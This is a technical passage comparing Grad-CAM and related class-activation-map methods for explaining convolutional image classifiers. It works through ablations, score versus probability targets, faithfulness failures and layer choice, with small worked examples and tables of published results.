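For an ablation study in the same preprint, Selvaraju and colleagues changed one step at a time and remeasured the top-1 localization error. The standard method's error is 59.65 per cent here, not 56.51 per cent as above, because they used one crop of each image instead of ten.

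| Version of Grad-CAM | Top-1 localization error (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.65 |
| No final ReLU | 74.98 |
| Absolute value of each gradient | 58.19 |
| Largest gradient in each feature map instead of the average | 59.96 |
| Guided backpropagation's rule at the ReLUs | 59.14 |
| Deconvnet's rule at the ReLUs | 83.95 |

Removing the final ReLU raises the error by 15 points. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute this to negative cells, which they take as a sign of confusion between several objects in the picture. But a threshold at 15 per cent of the maximum already excludes negative cells, so the size of the increase probably depends on how the program rescales the map. If the program stretches the values in [[2, −1.5], [0, 2]] to the range from 0 to 1, the cell with the value 0 becomes 1.5/3.5 = 0.43. That is above the threshold of 0.15, so a cell with no evidence for the class ends up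 inside the box. Anyone who wants to keep the negative values can avoid this problem by using a colour scale centred on zero.

Taking the absolute value of each gradient lowers the error slightly. In the 2 by 2 example, the weights become 1 and 0.5 and the map becomes [[2, 1.5], [0, 2]]. The top right cell, which counted against the class, is now almost as bright as the cells that counted for it. This does little harm on ImageNet because most of its pictures contain only one class of object, so the test doesn't fully measure whether a map is class-discriminative, as Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that the maps looked a bit worse.

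Like absolute gradients, the guided rule lowers the localization error, in its case by half a point, but makes the maps less class-discriminative. The deconvnet's rule gives by far the worst result. A programmer who chose a version by localization error alone would pick absolute gradients or the guided rule, and would lose some of the class discrimination that distinguishes Grad-CAM from guided backpropagation.

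Using the largest gradient in each feature map barely changes the error. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that a maximum is more sensitive to noise than an average. Taking the maximum also discards negative gradients whenever the map contains a larger value. In the example, the largest gradient for A2 is 0, so the evidence against the class is lost before the maps are added.

Several later methods, including Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, also apply a ReLU to the gradients. Cai objects that this removes negative terms that would have offset positive ones. In Cai's analysis, the weighted sum at a cell approximates that cell's contribution to the output, so the ReLU should come after the sum, where it removes the cells with a negative total. Cai's example is a picture of a cat and a dog with the target "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid that ResNet-18 ranked as the least likely class. A good map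 for the orchid should avoid both animals, and Cai considers the maps from these later methods problematic.

### Class score or probability

Grad-CAM can explain any number that the network computes by differentiable steps, such as a class score, a softmax probability or the score of a word in a caption. Selvaraju and colleagues used the class score for classifiers. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, mention programs that use the probability instead. The choice affects the map because a probability depends on every class score:

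∂P_c/∂S_c = P_c (1 − P_c), and ∂P_c/∂S_k = −P_c P_k for any other class k.

Cai works out what follows for the heatmap. Let M_c be the weighted sum for class c before the final ReLU, with the class score as the target. With the probability as the target, the weighted sum is:

P_c · Σ_{k≠c} P_k (M_c − M_k)

The probability map therefore shows where the evidence for class c exceeds the evidence for its competitors, with more probable competitors counting more. Suppose a network has only two classes, "cat" and "dog", and gives "cat" a probability of 0.6. A cell on the cat has M_cat = 2 and M_dog = 0, and a cell on the dog has M_cat = 1 and M_dog = 3, perhaps because fur raises both scores. The class score map for "cat" highlights both animals, with values of 2 and 1. In the probability map, the cat cell gets 0.6 × 0.4 × (2 − 0) = 0.48 and the dog cell gets 0.6 × 0.4 × (1 − 3) = −0.48, so only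 the cat remains after the ReLU.

Cai found this pattern with ResNet-18. In a photograph of a boxer and a tiger cat, the cat map computed from the class score also covered the boxer, but the one computed from the probability did not. Selvaraju and colleagues had separated the same two kinds of animal using class scores, so the problem doesn't occur in every network.

The probability map can fail when the network gives a class a probability close to 1. Each term contains P_k, the probability of another class, and these probabilities all approach zero as P_c approaches 1. In Cai's example, ResNet-18 classified a photograph of an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, and the class score map marked the animal but the probability map did not. Dividing the map by its largest value may not fix this, because in the single-precision arithmetic that most programs use, a probability this high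 rounds to exactly 1 and P_c(1 − P_c) becomes zero.

Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities over class scores, partly because networks are trained by minimizing a loss that depends on the probabilities. For a correctly classified image, the gradient of the usual loss is −1/P_c times the gradient of P_c, so only that probability's gradient is needed to compute it. Using class scores would require the gradients of all the scores. But Lerma and Lucas make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients, including Grad-CAM, which they say may do better with class scores.

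They also tried the logarithm of the probability and saw hardly any difference in Grad-CAM maps. This is because the gradient of ln P_c is the gradient of P_c divided by P_c, so all the weights change by the same factor, which normalization removes. The logarithm helps when P_c is so small that its gradient would be lost in rounding, but not when P_c is close to 1.

Another objection to the class score map is that softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the image to every class score leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged, but changes the gradient of each score by the gradient of the added function. They make this argument for gradients with respect to pixels and list Grad-CAM's paper among those that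 use individual class scores. Lerma and Lucas apply the argument to activations inside the network as well.

In the 2 by 2 example, adding the sum of the four cells of A2 to every class score raises all the scores by 3 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The gradient for A2 changes from [[0, −2], [0, 0]] to [[1, −1], [1, 1]], so its weight changes from −0.5 to 0.5. The Grad-CAM map changes from [[2, 0], [0, 2]] to [[2, 1.5], [0, 2]]. The top right cell now counts for the class instead of against it, although the original and modified networks make the same predictions. A map computed from the probability would be identical for both networks.

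This proves that class score maps can differ between equivalent networks, but not that ordinary training produces such differences. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why gradients in ordinary classifiers are so orderly. They hypothesize that the class scores also form a rough model of what images of each class look like. When they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, to improve this implicit model, its input gradients became more structured. Making the implicit model worse made the gradients less structured. If they are right, a gradient map for "cat" partly shows what the implicit model represents as a typical cat, which may not be what distinguishes cats from dogs.

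Two other papers give some support for explaining probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that CAM-family methods tend to perform better when they explain probabilities. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) reimplemented an earlier method and concluded that starting the backward pass at the softmax output gives a more relevant explanation of why the network chose one class over others. It adds that some methods need small changes for this, such as removing a ReLU.

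Cai proposes a compromise target, the sum of the class score and the logarithm of the probability. The weighted sum for this target is M_c + Σ_{k≠c} P_k (M_c − M_k). The first term remains when the network is certain, and the rest dims regions that favour a competing class. In Cai's pictures, the map for this target still highlighted the axolotl but not the boxer. Computing both the class score map and the probability map takes little extra time, and where they differ, the marked region probably supports several classes.

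One also has to choose which class to explain. Cai uses the class the network predicted, even when it is wrong, because using the correct class would mix up the explanation's quality with the network's accuracy. In one example, ResNet-18 misclassified a tiger shark as a hammerhead, and the map for "hammerhead" marked the shark's tail. Cai says a user may infer that the tail looked like a hammerhead to the network, but the map alone does not establish this.

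### Multiplying the map by a guided map

Selvaraju and colleagues add fine detail to a Grad-CAM map by enlarging it to the size of the image and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation map for the same class:

Guided Grad-CAM = enlarged Grad-CAM map × guided backpropagation map

The top row of the enlarged example, divided by its largest value, is (1, 0.5, 0). If the guided map has the values (0.2, −0.6, 0.9) there, the product is (0.2, −0.3, 0). The strongest guided value in this row becomes zero because the Grad-CAM value at that pixel is zero. Negative values in the guided map stay negative.

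Selvaraju and colleagues also tried the deconvnet in place of guided backpropagation. The results were similar, but the deconvnet maps had artefacts and were generally noisier.

The product needs two backward passes. Both should start from the same target, but Grad-CAM's weights should come from ordinary gradients, and only the pass to the pixels should use the guided rule. If a program changes the ReLUs first and then computes both maps, it produces the guided-rule version from the ablation table, which is less class-discriminative. The mistake isn't visible in the resulting picture. It is safest to compute the Grad-CAM map before changing the ReLUs, or to restore the ordinary rule before computing it.

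Selvaraju and colleagues say that Guided Grad-CAM for "tiger cat" highlights the cat's stripes, which matter for recognising that kind of cat. The picture is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Grad-CAM determined only the region. The stripes come from the guided backpropagation map, which was nearly the same for "boxer". Testing whether the stripes matter would require blurring them and checking whether the "tiger cat" score falls.

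### Regions that lower the class score

The final ReLU discards every cell with a negative sum. Selvaraju and colleagues recover these cells by reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging them:

α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij −∂S_c / ∂A^k_ij

The rest of the computation stays the same. In the 2 by 2 example, the weights become −1 and 0.5, the weighted sum is [[−2, 1.5], [0, −2]] and the map is [[0, 1.5], [0, 0]]. This is the part that the ReLU removed from the standard map, with its sign reversed. A program that saves the weighted sum before the ReLU can therefore display both maps without a second backward pass.

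The Grad-CAM paper calls the result a counterfactual explanation. In its photograph of a cat and a dog, the counterfactual map for one animal should mark the other. According to the paper, removing what lies in the marked regions would make the network more confident in the chosen class. The method doesn't remove anything, though, so this is a prediction based on gradients. It can fail if the score responds differently to a large change than to a tiny one. It can also fail because confidence depends on all the scores. For example, painting over a patch of background might raise the score for "cat" by 1 and the score for "dog" by 2, which would make "cat" less probable.

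A map of this kind also doesn't show which class the marked region supports. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) builds on Grad-CAM to answer a more specific question, "Why P, rather than Q?", where P is the predicted class and Q is an alternative the user names. It keeps Grad-CAM's weighted sum of feature maps but computes the gradients from a loss that involves both classes. Like the negated map, this method doesn't require changing the image.

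### A clear map for a class the network rejects

Selvaraju and colleagues also computed maps for an adversarial image, which has been changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network misclassify it. The original photograph showed a boxer and a tiger cat, and VGG-16 gave "boxer" a probability of 0.40. After the changes, it gave "airliner" more than 0.9999, "tiger cat" 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ and "boxer" 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still marked the right animals.

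"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" presents the "tiger cat" map for an adversarial image as evidence of robustness to adversarial noise. The network gave "airliner" a probability of 0.9999 and "tiger cat" only 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the example also shows why a heatmap's brightness is a poor guide to confidence. The map uses only the gradient of the tiger cat score, so the airliner score doesn't affect it. The probabilities imply that the airliner score was about 37 higher, since ln(0.9999 / 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷) ≈ 37. Adding a positive constant to the airliner score would make the cat even less probable but leave its map unchanged. Normalizing the map then hides how weak the evidence for the cat was.

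The map's maximum before normalization keeps some of the information that normalization removes, and the modified pointing game used it to reject absent classes. It is not a probability, because it depends on the scale of the layer's activations and gradients and on the number of cells. If the caption gave the probability of the displayed class and a second map for the predicted class appeared beside the first, a viewer of the cat's heatmap would know that the network had classified the picture as an airliner.

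## When Grad-CAM marks regions the network did not use

Grad-CAM applies one averaged weight to a whole feature map, so its heatmap can mark places that contributed nothing to the class score. This happens when later layers use a feature in one part of the image but not in another.

### The 2 by 2 example with a linear score

Suppose that in the example with two feature maps, a single final layer computes the class score from the eight activations. Each gradient is then the weight that this layer gives to one activation. A1 = [[2, 0], [0, 2]] has the weights [[4, 0], [0, 0]], and A2 = [[0, 3], [0, 0]] has the weights [[0, −2], [0, 0]]. Multiplying each activation by its own weight and adding the two results gives:

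[[4 × 2, −2 × 3], [0, 0]] = [[8, −6], [0, 0]]

These values add up to 2, the class score. The upper left cell raises the score by 8, the upper right cell lowers it by 6 and the bottom row has no effect. Grad-CAM's map for the same numbers was [[2, 0], [0, 2]], which marks the lower right cell as strongly as the upper left one. The feature in A1 is present in both cells, but the final layer uses it only in the upper left. Grad-CAM marks both because it averages the weights 4, 0, 0 and 0 and applies the result, 1, to every cell.

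A strong activation in an unused cell makes the error worse. If the lower right activation of A1 rises from 2 to 20, the score stays at 2, but the Grad-CAM map becomes [[2, 0], [0, 20]]. After normalization, the only cell that supports the class has brightness 0.1, while the unused cell has brightness 1.

*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) calls this a violation of the dummy axiom, which requires that an input with no effect on the output receive no credit. Grad-CAM can violate the axiom whenever the gradients vary across a feature map.

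### HiResCAM and its guarantee

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the average. Their method multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

L_HiResCAM = ReLU( Σ_k ∂S_c/∂A^k ⊙ A^k )

The symbol ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication. In code, this multiplication replaces the lines that compute and apply the weights. The forward and backward passes are the same as in Grad-CAM.

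Draelos and Carin prove that the HiResCAM map is correct for the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in one fully connected layer. The class score of such a network is a sum of weights times activations, plus a constant. The gradients of the score are those weights, so HiResCAM's products of gradient and activation are the terms of the sum. A cell's value before the final ReLU is therefore exactly what that cell contributed to the score.

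Grad-CAM matches both CAM and HiResCAM in networks that end in global average pooling and one fully connected layer. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples, so Grad-CAM doesn't have this problem at the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet-50. The problem does affect VGG-16, but the proof for HiResCAM doesn't cover that network because it ends in three fully connected layers.

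With several layers and ReLUs above the feature maps, the product can be wrong. One cause is saturation. If a cell has the activation x = 3 and the score is min(x, 1), the gradient is zero, so HiResCAM leaves the cell blank even though the whole score depends on it. The product can also have the wrong sign. If the score is |x − 2|, which layers with ReLUs can compute, the gradient at x = 3 is 1 and HiResCAM gives the cell a value of 3, but removing the cell would raise the score from 1 to 2.

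*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* addresses this with integrated gradients. The method scales the feature maps from a baseline, usually zero, up to their actual values, averages the gradients along this path and multiplies the average by the activations. For min(x, 1), the gradient is 1 over the first third of the path and 0 afterwards, so the cell receives 1/3 × 3 = 1, the whole score. For |x − 2|, it receives −1, which matches the change in the score when the cell is added. The method needs a backward pass for every step.

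Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient method with a guarantee for every architecture and layer. For sensitive applications, they recommend choosing a network that suits the explanation method, either one with global average pooling for CAM or one with a single fully connected layer for HiResCAM.

### How far the two maps differ in trained networks

To find out how much averaging matters in practice, Draelos and Carin used PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs in which people outlined objects from 20 classes. They trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 on 7,087 images and tested them on 1,449. Both variants end in one fully connected layer without global average pooling, because with pooling the two methods would agree.

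They first measured the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between each map and the locations that the network used. For Grad-CAM on the ResNet variant, the average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class because, in these networks, the HiResCAM map is by definition the record of the locations used, so the experiment compared it with itself. The Grad-CAM distances confirm that averaging changes the maps of trained networks, but it is hard to tell from them how different the maps look.

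Next, they compared the maps with the outlines of the objects using intersection over union, which is the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the total area they cover together. With the ResNet variant, Grad-CAM scored 31.8 per cent and HiResCAM 29.1 per cent; with the DenseNet variant, they scored 29.4 and 28.9 per cent. Draelos and Carin, like Cai, don't treat overlap with the object as evidence that a map explains the network.

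They also showed 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet variant to 42 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, without saying which method had made which map. Five workers answered three questions about each pair, giving 3,750 answers. The workers more often judged Grad-CAM's marked area to be larger than HiResCAM's for 16 of the 20 classes, and smoother or rounder for all 20. They also tended to find Grad-CAM's maps more plausible, although these were less faithful. For 18 classes, they more often judged Grad-CAM to be the one focused on the named object. For sofas, 80 per cent of the answers on focus favoured Grad-CAM and 13 per cent favoured HiResCAM.

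Grad-CAM sometimes marks a smaller area than HiResCAM. For potted plants, HiResCAM's area was rated larger in 68 per cent of the answers and Grad-CAM's in only 22 per cent. In one photograph, Grad-CAM marked only the plant, while HiResCAM also marked other parts of the picture that had raised the score.

Draelos and Carin show two lung abnormalities on chest CT scans for which HiResCAM marked the lungs but Grad-CAM marked the body wall and the heart. A doctor reading the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected a network that based its predictions on the correct organ. We can't estimate how often this happens from two selected scans.

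### Other ways to weight the feature maps

Most other variants of Grad-CAM keep one weight per feature map and change how they compute it.

**Grad-CAM++** is meant for pictures with several objects of the same class. It discards negative gradients, multiplies each positive one by a coefficient and adds up the results. The coefficient is 1 / (2 + g · ΣA^k), where g is the gradient at a cell and ΣA^k is the sum of all activations in the feature map.

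**XGrad-CAM**, from *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020), also averages the gradients, but counts each one in proportion to the activation at its cell. The weight of A1 in the example is (2 × 4 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 2. One purpose is conservation, meaning the values in the map should add up to the class score.

**Ablation-CAM** computes the weights without gradients. It sets each feature map to zero in turn, reruns the rest of the network and uses the relative fall in the score as that map's weight. In the example, removing A1 lowers the score from 2 to −6, so its weight is (2 − (−6))/2 = 4. Removing A2 raises the score from 2 to 8, so its weight is (2 − 8)/2 = −3.

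**LayerCAM** multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell, like HiResCAM, but sets negative gradients to zero first. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues designed it to combine maps from several layers, so that deeper layers give an object's rough position and shallower ones add its details. They tested it on localization and segmentation.

All of these methods can be worked out by hand for the 2 by 2 example:

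| Method | Weight of A1 | Weight of A2 | Map before the final ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | −0.5 | [[2, −1.5], [0, 2]] |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 | 0 | [[0.44, 0], [0, 0.44]] |
| XGrad-CAM | 2 | −2 | [[4, −6], [0, 4]] |
| Ablation-CAM | 4 | −3 | [[8, −9], [0, 8]] |
| LayerCAM | one per cell | one per cell | [[8, 0], [0, 0]] |
| HiResCAM | one per cell | one per cell | [[8, −6], [0, 0]] |

XGrad-CAM's values add up to 2, as they should, but half of A1's contribution is in the wrong place. Ablation-CAM uses no gradients and measures exactly how much each feature map contributed to the score, yet it still marks the lower right cell. The error therefore comes from applying one weight to a whole feature map.

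LayerCAM leaves the unused cell blank. It differs from HiResCAM when one feature map supports the class and another opposes it at the same position. If their contributions are 8 and −10, HiResCAM adds them to get −2, which the ReLU sets to zero, while LayerCAM drops the −10 and keeps the 8.

**Score-CAM** (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) needs the image as well as the feature maps. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to values between 0 and 1 and multiplies the image by it. It then runs the network on each masked image and subtracts the class's score for a baseline image from its score for the masked one. A softmax over the differences gives the weight of each feature map.

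Score-CAM was developed because a gradient weight can misrepresent what a feature map contributes. Its paper compares three feature maps from one picture, with Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The map with the largest weight covered the animal's head, but showing the network only that region raised the score least. This comparison has a weakness because a masked picture is unlike anything in the training set. Score-CAM also applies a softmax that makes every weight positive, so a feature map that counts against the class gets a small weight instead of a negative one.

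Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM take about as much computation as Grad-CAM, as does LayerCAM when it uses a single layer. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM need a forward pass for every feature map, and the last convolutional layer has 512 feature maps in VGG-16 and 2,048 in ResNet-50. Ablation-CAM needs to rerun only the layers above the chosen one, but Score-CAM reruns the whole network, which is why it was so slow in Cai's comparison.

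### Is Grad-CAM++ just Grad-CAM with positive gradients?

Lerma and Lucas (2022) argue in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* that the coefficients in Grad-CAM++ have almost no effect. If g · ΣA^k is small compared with 2, every coefficient is close to 1/2. The weight is then about half the sum of the positive gradients, and normalization removes the factor of 1/2.

They checked this on VGG-16. For one image, g · ΣA^k mostly lay between −0.2 and 0.15, so most coefficients fell between 0.48 and 0.53. The pattern held for 10,000 ImageNet-style photographs, apart from outliers. The denominator can come close to zero, and the most extreme coefficients were about −1.4 million and 560,000. There is no reason for a cell to be that important, so these values are a numerical fault.

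Other networks should have similar coefficients. In a network with global average pooling, g · ΣA^k equals feature map k's contribution to the class score. ResNet-50 divides the score among 2,048 feature maps, so if the score is 20, the average contribution is about 0.01 and the coefficient is 1/2.01, or 0.498. The approximation fails when a single feature map dominates, as in the 2 by 2 example, where the coefficient is 1/18.

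Lerma and Lucas also criticise the derivation of Grad-CAM++. It requires the weighted feature maps to add up to the class score, which gives one equation per class for thousands of unknown coefficients, so there are infinitely many solutions. The derivation gets a single solution by differentiating both sides as if the coefficients were constants. Differentiating ax = x² in the same way gives a = 2x, although the correct answer is a = x.

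Finally, they multiplied images by the heatmaps, ran the network on the results and compared the probabilities of the correct class. They used 4,219 images that VGG-16 had classified correctly with a probability above 0.5. The table shows the geometric mean of the ratio between two methods' probabilities, where 1 means no difference.

| Comparison | Maps computed from class scores | Maps computed from probabilities |
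|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ to Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Positive gradients only to Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ to positive gradients only | 1.06 | 1.01 |

The argument holds well for maps computed from probabilities, but "equivalent" is too strong for maps computed from class scores. For class scores, the average difference is only 6 per cent, but the difference varies widely between images, and a ratio of 1.5 in either direction is within one standard deviation of no difference. Gradients of a probability are often tiny, which would keep g · ΣA^k small and explain the better agreement for probabilities.

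Most of Grad-CAM++'s advantage on this test therefore comes from discarding negative gradients, the step that Cai criticises for losing evidence against a class. The advantage doesn't refute Cai, because a heatmap without negative weights tends to cover more of the picture, and leaving more of the picture visible can raise the probability by itself.

### A network that cannot use the bottom of the picture

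It is usually impossible to be certain that a trained network ignored part of an image. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) avoided this problem by building networks in which part of the image cannot affect the output.

They began with a theorem about an untrained network that has one convolutional layer with V filters, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps to zero and drew all other weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at row i and column j satisfies:

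E[L_ij] ≥ (V − 20)/√V · √(h′w′ / 16π) · τ²/(hw) · ‖m‖

Here h and w are the height and width of the feature maps before pooling, h′ and w′ are the height and width after pooling, and ‖m‖ is the square root of the summed squared pixel values in the image patch beneath the cell. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black. The same bound applies to the upper and lower halves, even though the lower half cannot affect the score.

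The theorem shows only that Grad-CAM has no mechanism for leaving the unused half blank. Random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so before the final ReLU a cell's weighted sum is positive about half the time. The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the average must be above zero. The theorem does not cover what happens after training.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a modified VGG-16 on ImageNet so that it could not use the bottom part of the image. They removed the last max-pooling layer, which left feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, and fixed the first fully connected layer's weights for the bottom nine rows of cells at zero. The cells just above those rows still receive information from pixels further down, so only the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows, or 24 per cent of the image, have no influence. The network was still a reasonable classifier, with a top-1 accuracy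 of 66.5 per cent, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same design without the zeros.

They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each set with one picture for each of 100 animal classes. Every picture has one animal in the part the network can use and another of the same class at the bottom. For the first set, STACK-MIX, they joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another. The joins are obvious, so for the second set, STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to make pictures of one animal on top of another, then cropped them to fit.

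For each map, they divided the L2 norm of the unused part (the square root of its summed squared values) by the L2 norm of the whole map. The table gives the average ratio, multiplied by 100. It also includes Opti-CAM, which searches for the weights that maximise the class's score on a masked image, and Eigen-CAM, which uses principal component analysis of the feature maps.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
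|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

The measure uses squares, so these numbers are not percentages of the heatmap. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49, which is 100 times the square root of 0.24. Grad-CAM's score of 22.7 means that about 5 per cent of the map's summed squares lie in the unused part. That is much less than in a uniform map, but it should be zero. Eigen-CAM does no better than a uniform map. The small differences between Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM mean little, since results for single images typically varied by around 10 points.

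Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM fail here for the reason the 2 by 2 example suggests. The convolutional layers process the whole picture, so a feature map that responds to a fox responds to both foxes. If that feature map gets a high weight because of the upper fox, the methods also highlight the lower one. LayerCAM was not in the comparison, but it would leave the bottom nine rows of cells blank because their gradients are zero.

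HiResCAM's perfect score does not reflect the opposite error, which is leaving regions blank that can affect the output. Its enlarged map is blank over the bottom 61 per cent of the image, but only 24 per cent of the image has no influence on the output. The remaining 37 per cent can affect the output through the cells above it, and HiResCAM cannot mark any of it. The proof for HiResCAM is also limited because it concerns the cells of the last feature maps, and each cell summarises a much larger area of the image than the small square it covers in the heatmap.

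### Choosing between the maps

Speed is a reason to prefer Grad-CAM to Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, but not to HiResCAM, which is equally fast. A better argument for Grad-CAM is that its broader map may include context the network used. When a cell on a boat responds partly to the water around it, a map that marks only that cell leaves out some of the evidence. Grad-CAM may happen to mark the water too, but it spreads to wherever the same features are active, which need not be where the information came from. In the potted plant photograph, HiResCAM, not Grad-CAM, marked the surroundings.

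Averaging the gradients can also help when many layers separate the feature maps from the output, because gradients there can vary erratically from cell to cell and averaging smooths them. HiResCAM does not average, so it keeps this variation. Applied to the image itself, it multiplies the gradient by the image, and the result is as noisy as other pixel-level maps.

Recent papers offer no agreed replacement. Eshghi and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review that no single ranking of the methods makes sense. They consider gradient-based methods suitable for general explanation and debugging, gradient-free methods for cases where gradients are unstable, and high-resolution methods such as LayerCAM for fine boundaries. In 2025, Cai proposed explaining the class score plus the logarithm of the probability, which changes where the gradients start but not the averaging.

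Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026) argue in *DD-CAM* that existing methods combine too many feature maps. Their program sets groups of feature maps to zero and discards a group if the predicted class stays the same. It continues until removing any one remaining map would change the prediction. It then weights each remaining map by how much the class score falls without it.

For networks with a single fully connected layer, Khadka and colleagues save time by testing each feature map only once. The resulting set is not always minimal, although they state that it is. Suppose three feature maps contribute 1, 3 and −3.5 to the predicted class's lead over the only other class, which makes the lead 0.5. Removing the first or the second map loses the lead, so both are kept. Removing the third does not, so it is dropped. But without the third map, the second is enough to keep the lead, so the first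 is no longer needed.

DD-CAM also uses one weight per feature map. If the network in the 2 by 2 example predicts the class whenever its score is positive, A1 alone preserves the prediction. The map is then A1, [[2, 0], [0, 2]], and the unused cell is still just as bright.

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM use the same activations and gradients, so a program can compute both from one backward pass. For feature maps that enter a global average pooling layer followed by one linear layer, the two results should be identical after normalization, and any difference beyond rounding points to a mistake in the code. In other networks, a region that only one method marks is worth covering before running the network again to see whether the output changes.

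## Choosing the layer, and using the methods on transformers, captioning and segmentation

Grad-CAM works on any convolutional layer. Earlier layers have larger feature maps, which give finer heatmaps, but their features are less useful for telling classes apart. The last convolutional layer is therefore the usual choice, even though its heatmap is the coarsest.

### How much of the image a cell covers

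In a 14 by 14 heatmap, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, and enlarging the heatmap adds no detail. The table compares three layers of VGG-16. The last column gives the area of the image that can affect a single cell, calculated from the filter sizes and pooling steps.

| Layer | Cells in a feature map | Pixels covered by a cell | Pixels that can affect a cell |
|---|---|---|---|
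| Last layer of the third group | 56 × 56 | 4 × 4 | 40 × 40 |
| Last layer of the fourth group | 28 × 28 | 8 × 8 | 92 × 92 |
| Last layer of the fifth group | 14 × 14 | 16 × 16 | 196 × 196 |

A bright cell in the last layer can therefore reflect something well outside the square of the image it covers. ResNet-50 ends with 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels.

This coarseness affects thin objects most. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as rough starting regions to train a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of a picture. The trained network missed bicycles, and they suggest that the 14 by 14 maps were too coarse for them. A bicycle tube 3 pixels wide fills less than a fifth of a cell's width.

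### Why earlier layers lose the class

Selvaraju and colleagues made "tiger cat" maps at different convolutional layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, an older and shallower network. In both networks, the closer a layer was to the input, the less well its map located the cat, because early layers respond only to small local patterns. This comparison was made by eye and for one class.

The change was more abrupt in a ResNet with 200 layers. Grad-CAM maps from neighbouring layers mostly looked alike, and the large changes came where the network reduces the dimensions of its feature maps. Grad-CAM separated the cat from the dog throughout the last set of equally sized blocks, but failed to do so in earlier sets. ResNets with 18 and 50 layers behaved similarly. Blocks of the same size probably give similar maps because each one only adds a correction to the features it receives.

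*There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) traces the failure to Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients. Because every cell in a feature map gets the same weight, the heatmap can separate two classes only if the activations already do. Suppose an early feature map responds to fur, with an activation of 1 on a cat and 1 on a dog. The gradient of the "tiger cat" score is 3 at the cat's cell and −1 at the dog's. The average is 1, so Grad-CAM marks both animals equally. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives 3 and −1, and only the cat remains after the ReLU. In the last convolutional layer, different feature maps respond to cats and dogs, so averaging does less harm.

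Rebuffi and colleagues tested this with the pointing game on 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. They also combined maps from several layers, for example by giving more weight to layers whose features predict the class better and then multiplying the maps. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Method | ResNet-50, best layer | ResNet-50, layers combined | VGG-16, best layer | VGG-16, layers combined |
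|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 90.3 | 90.5 | 86.6 | 80.6 |
| Gradient × activation, without averaging | 90.2 | 91.2 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 82.3 | 81.0 | 75.8 | 74.4 |

Grad-CAM works best at the last layer, where it does as well as the product without averaging. At most other layers of ResNet-50 it scores below 69.6 per cent, the score for always pointing at the centre of the picture. On VGG-16, adding the other layers lowers its accuracy by 6 points.

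Combining layers gives small gains for the unaveraged product, and the table slightly overstates them because it reports the best of several weighting schemes on the same test images. The gains are larger for pictures with a small object and at least one other class, where the product's accuracy on VGG-16 rises from 74.5 to 77.4 per cent.

The last convolutional layer is the sensible default for Grad-CAM. If the heatmap is too coarse, HiResCAM or LayerCAM is a better choice than Grad-CAM at an earlier layer, because neither averages the gradients. Choosing the layer before looking at the maps avoids picking a layer because its map looks the most convincing.

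### Captions and answers to questions

For a network that writes captions, Selvaraju and colleagues used the logarithm of the caption's probability as Grad-CAM's target. Their captioning network reads the image with VGG-16 and then produces the words one at a time with a recurrent network. The log probability of the caption is a sum over its words:

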